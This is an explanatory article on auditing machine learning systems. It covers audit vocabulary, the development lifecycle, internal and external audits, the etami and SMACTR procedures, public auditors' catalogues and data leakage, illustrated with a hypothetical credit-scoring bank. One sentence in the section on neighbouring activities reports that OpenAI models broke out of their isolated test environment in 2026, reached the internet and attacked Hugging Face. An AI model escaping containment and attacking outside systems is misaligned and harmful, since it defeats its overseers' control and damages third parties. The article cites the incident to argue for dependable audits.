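# Auditing machine learning systems across the development lifecycle

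## What is an audit of a machine learning system?

An audit of a machine learning system is a systematic comparison of the system, and of how people built and run it, with criteria stated in advance. Auditors base the comparison on evidence and report the results. Machine learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and employers to sort CVs. Some organisations audit their own systems, and some systems are audited by outsiders.

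The vocabulary of auditing predates machine learning, and much of it comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency that reproduces ISO's wording, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it satisfies the criteria. A criterion is a requirement precise enough for evidence to settle whether the organisation being audited, called the auditee, meets it. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows criteria to come from published standards, laws, and an organisation's own policies and plans. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the basic vocabulary of testing and certification, the auditor needs the criteria before starting because they determine which information to collect.

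ERA's glossary entry *Audit evidence* defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Its entry *Audit findings* defines a finding as the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion. The result is either conformity or nonconformity, sometimes with a suggestion for improvement.

A hypothetical bank, the auditee, uses a credit-scoring model to estimate each applicant's chance of default. One criterion is that among borrowers to whom the model gave a default risk below 5%, no more than 5% of any age group actually default within two years. The auditors pull the repayment records of 6,000 such borrowers. Overall, 234 of them (3.9%) defaulted, but among the 1,200 borrowers under 25, 96 (8%) did. The repayment records are the evidence, and the finding is a nonconformity for the under-25s.

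A second criterion requires the bank to document where its training data came from. The auditors read the file, interview the data team and find the documentation complete, so the finding is conformity. The file also shows that the model learned from loans granted in branches between 2012 and 2018, when hardly anyone under 25 applied in a branch, which largely explains the 8%.

### Audits and neighbouring activities

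Several other activities examine machine learning systems, and people often confuse them with audits.

| Activity | Who does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Usually the developers, sometimes a test laboratory | Measurements, such as an error rate |
| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that plans to build or use the system | An account of whom the system could harm and what to do about it |
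| Audit | Auditors from inside or outside the auditee | A report with findings against criteria |
| Certification | An independent certification body | A written statement that requirements are met |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, often with government authority | Recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent |

The number an evaluation produces becomes audit evidence once a criterion sets a limit for it. A result of 8%, for example, is a finding only because the limit was 5%. An evaluation can also go well by its own measure without addressing the important question. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment during a performance test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), Aleksandra Sowa remarks drily that tests check whether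 a system does what its makers built it for, and that by this standard the models exceeded expectations. She sees the incident as a reason to want dependable audits.

Certification comes after the audit. In ISO/IEC's scheme, an audit is one way of gathering and judging the facts. Someone then reviews the results, decides whether they show that the object meets the requirements, and only then issues a statement. This is called certification if an independent body issues the statement, and a declaration if the provider does. The whole process is called conformity assessment. An audit can therefore result in a highly critical report and no certificate. Accreditation concerns the certifier's competence and impartiality, and gives a customer no direct evidence about the bank's model.

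People use the word "audit" more loosely than this. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, point out that ISO's standards for certification bodies use "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, whereas researchers use "audit" for both. ISO/IEC's own vocabulary also lists products among the things one can audit.

Much of what researchers publish as an audit would not count as one in an older industry. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on AI audits that look beyond the model to its connections with other components, users and systems. About two thirds of the 58 only proposed a method or concept. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half never used the word "auditor". The reviewers compared this with aerospace, where outside auditors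 work to a fixed standard, and concluded that the AI audits look more like evaluations. Their search ended in November 2024 and drew mainly on academic databases, so it probably undercounts commercial audits.

### From specification to operation

A machine learning system goes through six stages. In the bank's case, the first is specification, when the bank decides what the model should predict, for which applicants, and how much error it can tolerate. In the data stage, a team collects records of old loans, cleans them and labels each loan as repaid or defaulted. Model building means choosing a type of model and training it, which means using an algorithm to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions fit the old loans. In testing, engineers measure how well the model predicts the outcomes of loans they withheld from training. During deployment, the bank connects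 the model to its loan software and gives staff access to it. In operation, the bank monitors the model, retrains it periodically and eventually retires it.

Different authors divide the development lifecycle into different phases. Benbouzid and colleagues use four: formalisation, data management, model management and deployment. The phases don't run strictly in order, since engineers return to the data after a poor test result.

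Ordinary software passes through similar stages, but an auditor can examine it in ways that don't work for a learned model. The Common Criteria, for example, is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in such evaluations, a manufacturer's claim can be a list of supported encryption methods, versions and key lengths, and the tester checks each item. A learned component has no such list. Its behaviour is a function fitted to data, and no specification lists its typical failures, so testers have to discover them. *SoK* treats what a requirement for a classifier should assert as an open question.

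Aviation has the same difficulty. Its software standard, DO-178C, expects engineers to trace every requirement forward to code and all code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for machine learning because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, which no requirements document specifies. The paper adds that some models return different outputs for identical inputs. That is true of language models that pick their words by sampling, but a credit-scoring model with fixed weights will normally give the same applicant the same score. The bank's main problem is therefore traceability, since an auditor can read both the requirement and the weights but won't find any line in the weights that implements the requirement.

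Testers also face the problem that nobody knows the correct output for most inputs. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how development processes have to change for learned components, calls this the oracle problem. The bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

A model can also become less accurate over time. According to *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, a trained model depends on the data as it stood at the time of training. If interest rates double, households that looked safe in the old loan data start to miss payments, but the model still classifies them as safe. Such a change in the incoming data is called drift. The code still passes every check because it has not changed.

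### What a test of the finished product misses

Even thorough testing just before release can miss a problem in the data. The bank's developers withheld 2,000 loans from the branch archive and measured the model on them, but only 20 of those loans had gone to people under 25. Two defaults among the 20 would add a tenth of a percentage point to the overall default rate. The test set had the same gap as the training data because both came from the same archive. The auditors saw the problem only in the records of real customers, after the bank had lent the money.

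Wrong labels are even harder to detect. Suppose the data team had counted loans that customers repaid early as defaults. The model would learn to rate people who repay early as higher risks. The withheld loans would carry the same wrong label, so the model would get a good test score for repeating the mistake.

Faults can also come from the input data. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) recounts a case from Cathy O'Neil's work in which a woman with a competitive CV could not find a job because a vetting system used by many recruiters held a criminal offence against her. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone who had the same name and postcode. Testing the vetting system on accurate records would not have revealed the error.

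Mökander distinguishes narrow audits, which test a system's outputs for different inputs, from broad audits, which examine how an organisation develops and controls its systems. A practical advantage of narrow audits is that an outsider can often run one without the provider's cooperation. A narrow audit can establish that under-25s fare worse, but explaining why requires looking at the data, the testing procedure and the decisions behind them. Mökander wants narrow tests to form part of broad audits, and the bank's case supports him because neither of its two findings would have been much use alone.

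By the end of development, the data and models needed for a broad audit may no longer be available. Benbouzid and colleagues tested their procedure on a nearly finished system that recommends settings for a safety-relevant component. They could not get the actual data and all the models used in development, because some no longer existed in accessible form. Their second pilot was the vision module of a care robot still in research, and its team had not yet produced enough data and model records to audit. The early visit was still useful, because the team learned what to document for the next one. The group concluded that starting an audit later makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause and raises the cost of compliance, which is plausible, although two pilots are thin evidence.

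### Internal, customer and third-party audits

Audits differ in who carries them out as well as when. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a first-party activity is one that the provider performs on its own product, as when the bank's internal audit department examines the model. A second party has an interest in the product as a user. For example, a smaller lender that wants to license the model might send its own staff to examine it. A third party, such as a testing organisation, is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

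Internal auditors know the organisation and can ask for almost anything. Benbouzid and colleagues credit internal audits with getting developers to write documentation and risk analyses that would otherwise not exist. But outsiders have little reason to rely on these audits, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes to organisations conducting them in different ways and rarely sharing the results. An external audit costs more and can earn more trust if the auditor is independent and has enough access. Some external auditors have only the access of an ordinary customer, and Benbouzid and colleagues call their work "black box audits".

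Sources disagree about which audits count as first-party, third-party or external. Suppose a bank pays a consultant to audit its model. Under ISO/IEC's definition, this is a first-party activity if the consultant acts on the bank's behalf and under its control. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an independent auditor hired by the auditee, and "third-party" for one the auditee did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on audit policy in the United States, notes that some people would call the consultant a third party, while others would deny that paid work is external oversight at all. It also places journalists and academics outside the conventional meaning of an audit, however much they have exposed. By contrast, *AI auditing* (2024) accepts even a company's own staff as auditors if they are sufficiently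 separate from the engineers. Readers who see the phrase "independently audited" should therefore ask who paid, who controlled the work, and what the auditor could see.

### Origins

Part of this disagreement arises because the practice developed from more than one kind of auditing. One is financial auditing, which Mökander dates in its modern form from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and required directors to give investors audited accounts. From the 1980s, financial auditors also assessed the risks in a company's processes. Information-systems auditing applies similar practices to computer systems, and Benbouzid and colleagues modelled their procedure on the framework of ISACA, the professional body in that field.

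The second ancestor is the field test for discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts how, from the 1970s, American social scientists, advocates and community organisers sent real people to look for housing and measured how race affected their treatment. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) describes similar studies in which researchers send fictional CVs to employers. In the best-known of these, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback than similar CVs with Black-sounding names. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software in a comparable way and showed that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. These auditors aimed to expose a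 wrong, and they worked without an invitation from the people and companies they tested.

A third line of work began in Europe with ethics guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018. The guidelines, published in 2019, set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. After a trial phase that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the group turned the requirements into a list of questions, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The questions include whether developers can trace how they built the system and where the training data came from, and whether independent third parties can audit it. The group advises organisations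 to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before answering the questions.

ALTAI is a self-assessment rather than an audit. The organisation answers questions about its own system, may pick those it finds relevant, and gets no guarantee that the system meets the seven requirements. Benbouzid and colleagues still found the questions useful for auditing, and sorted them by lifecycle stage to decide where to look. In May 2021, the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer HHI, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies and the Federal Office for Information Security published a white paper with a roadmap for examining AI models over their entire lifecycle (Fraunhofer HHI, 2021). The EU's AI Act has since made some checks compulsory.

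### Improvement and trust

Audits serve two purposes that are hard to reconcile. Developers want to learn what is wrong while they can still fix it, so they need a long, frank list of weaknesses from someone who knows the system well, and they would prefer to keep it confidential. Loan applicants, customers and regulators want grounds for deciding whether to trust the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires that audits give these groups a definite outcome they can act on, such as pass or fail.

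Financial auditors have long faced this tension. Mökander, drawing on Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society*, notes that auditors have to be independent of the auditee, yet audits work best when the two cooperate. Companies responded by dividing the work among management, internal auditors and external auditors. Power also called the financial audit a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort, which can be misplaced. Mökander warns that safety audits carry the same risk, since they may become a box-ticking exercise and can leave people feeling safer than they are.

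Benbouzid and colleagues lean towards audits that help improve the system. For high-risk applications, they can imagine auditors and developers working together through every phase, with the auditor still somewhat adversarial. This would probably have revealed that young borrowers were missing from the bank's data before anyone trained a model. But an auditor who had spent a year advising the bank on its data would be judging their own advice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists possible safeguards, including legal liability for false assurance, government selection of the auditor, and a ban on selling the auditee other services. The ban makes the verdict more credible, but it also prevents auditors from being paid to help fix the faults they find.

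## How is an audit carried out, from planning to report?

Much of the literature on auditing machine learning systems offers principles or single-purpose tools and gives little guidance on the order of work. Benbouzid and colleagues wrote a step-by-step procedure for etami, a European consortium on ethical and trustworthy AI, and tried it on two real systems. Internal and external auditors can both use the procedure, which has the same three phases as an information-systems audit: planning, fieldwork and reporting.

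### Planning

The auditors begin by reading any earlier audit reports and working out which skills their team needs. Then they map the system onto a lifecycle model with four phases (formalisation, data management, model management and deployment), each divided into smaller steps. Formalisation, for example, covers the system's goals, its users, the people it affects, the metrics for judging it and an assessment of its impact. Model management begins with specifying the model, continues with choosing input variables and training, and ends with a quality check. For each step the auditors look for documentation, version records and a named person in charge.

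Auditors and auditee go through this map together and select the steps that matter for the system. Their selection determines which documents the auditors will request and which questions they will ask. In older fields, auditors can draw on records of past failures. The etami group found no adequate collection of such records for machine learning, and would like a shared register like those in aviation, with entries on which safeguards failed, which worked and what the incident cost. In the meantime, it took the questions from ALTAI, the European expert group's self-assessment list, and tagged each with the lifecycle steps it concerns. Auditors can then filter the questions by step in a spreadsheet. Those for the "user experience" step include whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it trained them to use the system properly.

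For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at an accountancy firm in the Netherlands. They were assembling a new list of questions from several frameworks for each client, and had trouble deciding which questions were relevant. Sewandono proposes having people with a stake in the system rank the topics. In a mock audit of Public Eye, Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, this method produced a list of questions on privacy, transparency and fairness. Ranking by stakeholders can give different results from the etami filter. If the auditors leave the data phase out of scope, the etami filter drops the questions that belong only to that phase, even if the people described in the data care about them most.

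### Fieldwork

During fieldwork, the auditors collect evidence that the auditee discloses and evidence that they gather themselves. Disclosed evidence includes datasheets, which describe a dataset's source and how it was collected, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance. The auditors have to rely on whoever filled these in. To gather their own evidence, they need access to the database, or permission to send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. They can then check the disclosed information and run experiments that the auditee has not tried.

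Sometimes the auditor writes the test inputs and an employee of the auditee runs them. According to *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Hauer, 2024), the auditee then doesn't have to build a secure interface for outsiders and can protect its trade secrets more easily. But the auditor can hardly check whether the employee ran the tests conscientiously and passed on the real results. The arrangement also doesn't suit methods in which each input depends on the previous output. Hauer considers a test more credible if an independent outsider both builds the test data and runs the test.

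After gathering evidence, the auditors run compliance tests, which compare what the auditee specified with what it built. A system can fail because the developers documented their data collection poorly, explained too little to users, or measured quality with an unsuitable metric. The last mistake is easy to make because there are more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine learning system, and many of them conflict. For example, if 4% of a bank's borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 96% accurate but identifies no defaulters.

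A system can also meet its specification and still do harm. Benbouzid and colleagues cite COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and blame its harm on a poor choice of performance measures. Auditors who suspect such a gap in a specification can devise custom tests. For instance, the specification of the bank in the previous section sets a limit for each age group but might not mention self-employed applicants, whose income varies from month to month. An auditor could test the model on them separately. However, custom tests make audits harder to compare, because two banks may both pass even though one was tested much more thoroughly.

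### Reporting

The report contains the results, the recommended measures and the conditions for the next audit. The next audit can follow on a fixed date or after an event, such as the system's move to a new social setting or a build-up of complaints. Before the next audit starts, the auditor must make sure that the auditee has carried out the recommendations.

Test conditions may differ from real use, so the etami group also suggests leaving some tests running after the audit. For example, the software could calculate a fairness measure for each batch of a thousand decisions and log any value below 95%. The next auditors would then have a record from daily operation.

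### A calibration assistant close to market

The first pilot concerned an industrial supplier's software, which helps engineers calibrate a complex safety component. The component is usually an electric actuator that moves a heavy object, and it has to work at any outside temperature and on a slope. Trained engineers used to find the settings by hand. The model draws on their knowledge to give the engineer a list of settings ranked by performance. The engineer chooses one and applies it manually. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine learning developer and the lead designer of the user interface.

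The filtered questions led the auditors to focus on privacy, transparency and robustness. They made no recommendation on privacy because, although the old dataset contained identifying records, the software collected no new data about its users and already complied with data protection law.

The auditors found more to criticise in the interface, which did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were or that an expert still had to supervise their use. Engineers might habitually accept the top recommendation, and the auditors proposed two ways to test for this. The supplier could start logging the engineers' choices and have other engineers check them or run the optimisation again. It could also shuffle the list to see whether engineers still picked the top entry when a better one was further down, which would show that they were relying on the ranking more than on their own judgement.

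To improve robustness, the auditors advised the supplier to document its design decisions, failures and near misses, and to keep monitoring near misses after launch. They also asked for written thresholds for acceptable performance under different conditions. A product can't fail a compliance test of its performance if there is no threshold, so it is surprising that one so close to market needed this advice. Once a beta version existed, the auditors wanted the supplier to test it with inputs designed to make it fail, especially unusual ones.

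### A care robot still in research

The second pilot examined the vision module of GARMI, a humanoid robot that assists elderly people in daily life. The module uses colour and depth cameras to perceive the room and the position of the patient's body, and it also analyses the patient's face. If it detects an expression of pain during a rehabilitation exercise, GARMI stops the exercise and goes into standby. The project lead and a team of ethicists who had previously assessed the project took part in the audit.

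The records were still too thin for a full audit, so the auditors sent the developers a questionnaire drawn from ALTAI. They suggested adapting datasheets and model cards to the project and tracking versions. Because the module records faces, gestures and body measurements, they also wanted explicit proof that it complied with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The project had already done a lot of work on its social consequences, including interviews and focus groups. The auditors put off the questions about diversity and discrimination until there was evidence to examine.

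A patient would mainly want to know how often the module overlooks pain. The pilot came too early to answer that.

### Audit coverage

Benbouzid and colleagues took a diagram of the lifecycle and coloured in the steps they had examined. The more steps are coloured, the higher the "audit coverage". They took the idea from software testing, where coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run.

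| Phase | Calibration assistant | GARMI's vision module |
|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | Examined | Examined |
| Data management | Left out of scope | Too few records |
| Model management | In scope, but all five steps recorded as "not known" | Not yet applicable |
| Deployment | Examined; no log of engineers' choices, several checks still to come | Not yet applicable |

Such a diagram lets readers see at once that neither pilot included a full check of the training data, but it is less clear why a step is missing. The text uses yellow for steps that the auditors thought irrelevant, while the captions describe the yellow steps as expected and missing. The difference matters because leaving out a relevant step may hide a fault. The group also gives two reasons for leaving out the calibration assistant's data: it came from older infrastructure that had already faced scrutiny, and the auditors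 could no longer get the actual data. Covering a step also doesn't mean examining it in depth, as the five "not known" entries for model management show.

The procedure's authors piloted it on two systems, but the pilots do not show that it finds faults reliably. Both systems came from members of the consortium, and one of the authors works at the institute behind GARMI. No second team audited the same systems, and nobody planted known faults to see whether the auditors would notice them. The paper reports no experiments by the auditors, so the pilots tried out the planning and document review, while independent tests remained recommendations. The group claims only to advance the discussion about good practice. One lesson it draws is that, before planning an audit, auditors should check whether the system has the necessary records and whether they have the necessary access.

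### SMACTR, a framework for internal auditors

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for auditors inside a company to examine a product before launch. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

| SMACTR stage | What the auditors do | Closest part of the etami procedure |
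|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and its social impact, and confirm the company's principles | Planning: formalisation steps |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview the engineers, start a list of possible failures | Planning: lifecycle map and ALTAI questions |
| Artifact collection | Check that datasheets, model cards and design documents exist | Fieldwork: disclosed evidence |
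| Testing | Try to provoke the listed failures and rank the risks | Fieldwork: compliance and custom tests |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Reporting |

The main difference between SMACTR and etami audits is SMACTR's list of possible failures. The list comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team goes through a design and asks how each part could fail. SMACTR auditors use the list to decide what to test first, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The etami auditors start from a ready-made set of questions, which is quicker, but a general list is less likely to include a failure specific to one product.

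Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary photo-booth company that wants its cameras to take a picture when a customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth could exclude people with autism, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger. The auditors then test the detector with images meant to confuse it, and find that it works less well for underrepresented groups. Possible remedies include retraining it on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. A second imaginary client wants software to screen for child abuse. Because a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death, the audit might end with the project being cancelled.

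If a document is missing, internal auditors may be able to make the product team write it, or write it themselves. But they share an interest with the people they audit, as the SMACTR team acknowledges. The etami group also objects that the company chooses the principles for its own audit, so it is debatable whether the result shows that a system is ethical. Both SMACTR cases are invented, so they are weaker evidence than the etami pilots.

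Researchers have adapted SMACTR for medical AI, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Their version, *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), recommends looking for errors in particular groups of patients and trying to provoke failures. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran this general kind of audit on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. In an ordinary performance test on 400 cases, half of them with fractures, the model scored an AUC of 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than a random one without.

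*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit nevertheless found conditions in which the model repeatedly failed. The model also detected a smaller share of fractures than expected at the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance. A high AUC doesn't rule this out, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score drops by the same amount, the order stays the same but more fractures fall below the threshold. This is only one audit, but it shows that an auditor's own tests can find faults that aren't visible in a good overall score.

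### How accountancy firms audit an opaque model

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* presents an approach from the accountancy firm KPMG. Its example is SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that approves loan applications, rejects them or passes them to staff. The auditors define the scope, analyse the risks, write a work programme, carry it out and report, much as in the etami procedure. For each criterion, they check both the company's controls and the system's behaviour.

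To assess fairness, auditors look for written policies on training data and bias, then compare approval rates for different ages or genders in a sample. For reliability, they read the system's error-rate logs, then feed it old applications to see whether it gives the same scores and decisions. For security, they check who has access to the model and the applicants' data, and whether five to ten data operations are properly encrypted.

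Repeating old cases, which accountants call reperformance, can reveal that somebody has changed the model without permission, but it is a poor test of whether the model is right. A model that underestimates the risk of lending to under-25s will repeat the error and pass. Compact recommends adding manual calculations for a sample of applications. If the model is opaque, however, a person can apply only the rules that turn a score into a decision, and has to accept the score itself.

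The accountants are more careful than the etami group about how much confidence a report may express. They say direct tests of the system support "reasonable assurance", while reviews of documents and controls support only the lower level, "limited assurance". By that standard, neither etami pilot could have offered more than limited assurance. The report must also name the parts of the system and the period that the auditors examined, disclose any restrictions on their access, and avoid promises about future performance.

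### When the auditee writes the specification

A compliance test can be no better than the specification it is based on, which the auditee usually writes. Benbouzid and colleagues concede that their audits depend heavily on this specification and can miss what it leaves out. Custom tests help if the auditor already suspects a problem. The group's remedy is to have the developers argue in writing that their system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge the argument.

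*Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Hauer, Adler and Zweig, applies assurance cases from safety engineering to fairness. An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The developers break their main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them, and state their assumptions along the way. In the paper's example of a hiring system, the main claim is that the system is fair enough to keep the risk of lawsuits low. One of the smaller claims is that nobody has published a new fairness measure that the developers ought to consider.

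A bank's developers might claim that their model reliably estimates the risk of default for all applicants. Their evidence would be the model's results on 2,000 loans withheld from training, assuming that those borrowers resemble future applicants. If an auditor asks for the borrowers' ages and learns that only 20 were under 25, the argument fails, because 20 borrowers are too few to show that the model is reliable for that age group. The auditor could find this flaw even if the bank's specification had never mentioned age.

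Hauer tried the method with the developers of software that schedules junior doctors' hospital training. The finished argument required about 80 pieces of evidence, and the software could not yet provide half of them. The argument gave the developers a list of things to build, but Hauer leaves open how useful such arguments are to auditors. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (2025) combines such arguments with a software tool that helps teams gather evidence from early design onwards. This could prevent the loss of records that hampered the calibration pilot.

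The developers still decide what to claim. If the bank had claimed only that its model was reliable for people like its past borrowers, the argument might have held, and the auditor would have had to think to ask who was missing.

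## What can go wrong at each stage of development, and what does the auditor check?

A list of typical faults helps auditors ask questions that a developer's claims would not prompt, such as who is missing from the training data. Public auditors in Europe have written such a list and organised it around how a system is built and run.

### The public auditors' catalogue

Supreme audit institutions check how governments spend public money. On 24 November 2020, those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper with an audit catalogue (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). They based it on their audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning, and research, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office. A companion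 tool lets auditors build a questionnaire for each audit.

The UK's National Audit Office summarises the problems the institutions identified, all of which a purely technical test could easily miss. Developers tend to concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will own the model may not explain their requirements to the developers, and then get a model that raises costs or slows routine work. Public bodies without their own experts buy a model from a supplier and don't know how to maintain it.

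The catalogue therefore covers project management and governance as well as data and model development. In the summary *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, recommends asking simple questions, such as whether there is a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave.

In the catalogue's audit process, auditors start with the documentation, then inspect the data and code, and finally repeat the training, testing and performance measurements themselves. Beckstrom thinks that auditors don't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, whereas the National Audit Office wants them to understand common programming languages and the basics of cloud services. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a generalist can review good documentation with help from staff who understand the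 model, but repeating the training takes someone who can run the code.

The institutions updated the catalogue in 2023, according to the *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* by Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office, which used the framework for its own audits. Brazil's audit office has since joined the group. The updated catalogue, presented in the UK National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, has six areas: governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, pre-deployment evaluation, change control, and live operation. The last three concern the period after the model is built, which Beckstrom's summary of the original catalogue hardly covers.

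Riksrevisjonen combined questions from the catalogue with others from the framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, which also covers simpler algorithms. It rates each answer low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and takes the average for each ethical principle. A system with two high ratings, one medium and one low gets 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. The average is easy to compare between systems but can hide a serious gap. Under equal treatment, for example, a low rating because the system discriminates counts no more than a low rating because the supplier's data are poorly documented. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level" because the requirements aren't equally relevant to every system.

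Such ratings also depend on the rater. In *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine* (Schwarz, 2025), two people independently assessed the same medical model using another list, which had 30 questions and also used a three-point scale. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They gave quite different answers to three questions.

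### Specification: a badly chosen target

A model can predict its target accurately and still do harm if the target is a poor substitute for what the organisation wants to know. The classic example is from US health systems, which use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

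The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them. If one of two equally ill patients receives $9,000 of care a year and the other, who can't easily get to a specialist, receives $5,000, a model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. A test of its cost predictions will find no error. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

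The auditor should ask for a document that states the system's purpose, the exact quantity the model predicts and the reason for choosing it. Riksrevisjonen also asks whether the owner, developers and users share an understanding of the purpose, and whether users took part in the development.

To check the target, the auditor needs a second measure of what the organisation cares about, independent of the target. The auditor then compares this measure between groups of people with the same score. In the health-care case, the second measure was signs of uncontrolled illness. Other organisations may have no such measure. For example, a bank that wants to know who can afford a loan has little evidence besides repayment.

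### Data: missing groups, wrong labels and unknown origins

The bank in the first section had an unrepresentative sample, with hardly any borrowers under 25. It may also have had a label error, if its staff had counted early repayments as defaults. Missing provenance, when nobody knows where the data came from, makes both faults harder to find. Without the record that the bank's loans came from branches, the auditors would have seen that young borrowers were rare but not why.

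The main record at this stage is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, modelling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators answer a fixed set of questions: why they created the dataset, what it contains, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. For the bank, the entry on collection would read "loans granted in branches, 2012 to 2018", and a reader could immediately ask about customers who apply online.

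A model card should cover the training and testing data and the intended use, and ideally report performance separately for each relevant group. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) points out that the European Data Protection Board's audit guidance treats model cards as the source of documented information about a system, including its risk management and impact.

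An auditor can check whether the sample is representative by comparing each group's share of the data with its share of the people the system will affect. If the organisation bought the system, the supplier has to provide enough information for this comparison, and Riksrevisjonen asks whether the buyer obtained it.

To check the labels, the auditor draws a random sample and has experts label it again without seeing the original labels. Suppose the experts disagree with the original labels on 14 of 200 loans. If the 14 have nothing in common, the errors will mostly make the model less precise. If 12 of them are early repayments, the data team has misunderstood a category, and the model will have learned the same mistake. To check provenance, the auditor can trace a few records back to the original file. Measures of data quality, such as the share of missing values, can supplement these checks.

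Privacy law makes it harder to compare groups. Beckstrom cites the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which an organisation may use only the personal data it needs. An organisation that never recorded its customers' ethnicity, for example, can't show that its data represent all ethnic groups. The auditor and the organisation therefore need to agree early on which characteristics the audit requires.

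### Model building and testing: data leakage

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training, so the model performs better on the test than it will on new cases. Beckstrom warns against the crudest form, in which developers test a model on the data they used to build it. But leakage can also occur when the training and test sets have no records in common.

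For example, a hospital might have 500 chest X-rays, five from each of 100 patients, half of whom have a lung disease. The developers shuffle the X-rays and put 400 in the training set and 100 in the test set. The probability that a test image's patient has all four of their other images in the test set is roughly 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test image shows a patient who has at least one other X-ray, with the same diagnosis, in the training set.

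If the model can recognise patients by the shape of their ribs and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them, it will classify almost all 100 test images correctly, even if it is right about only 70% of the patients it has never seen. If the developers instead assign whole patients, 80 to training and 20 to testing, the test set still contains 100 images, but the model will get only about 70 of them right. The second figure matters to the hospital because its future patients will be new.

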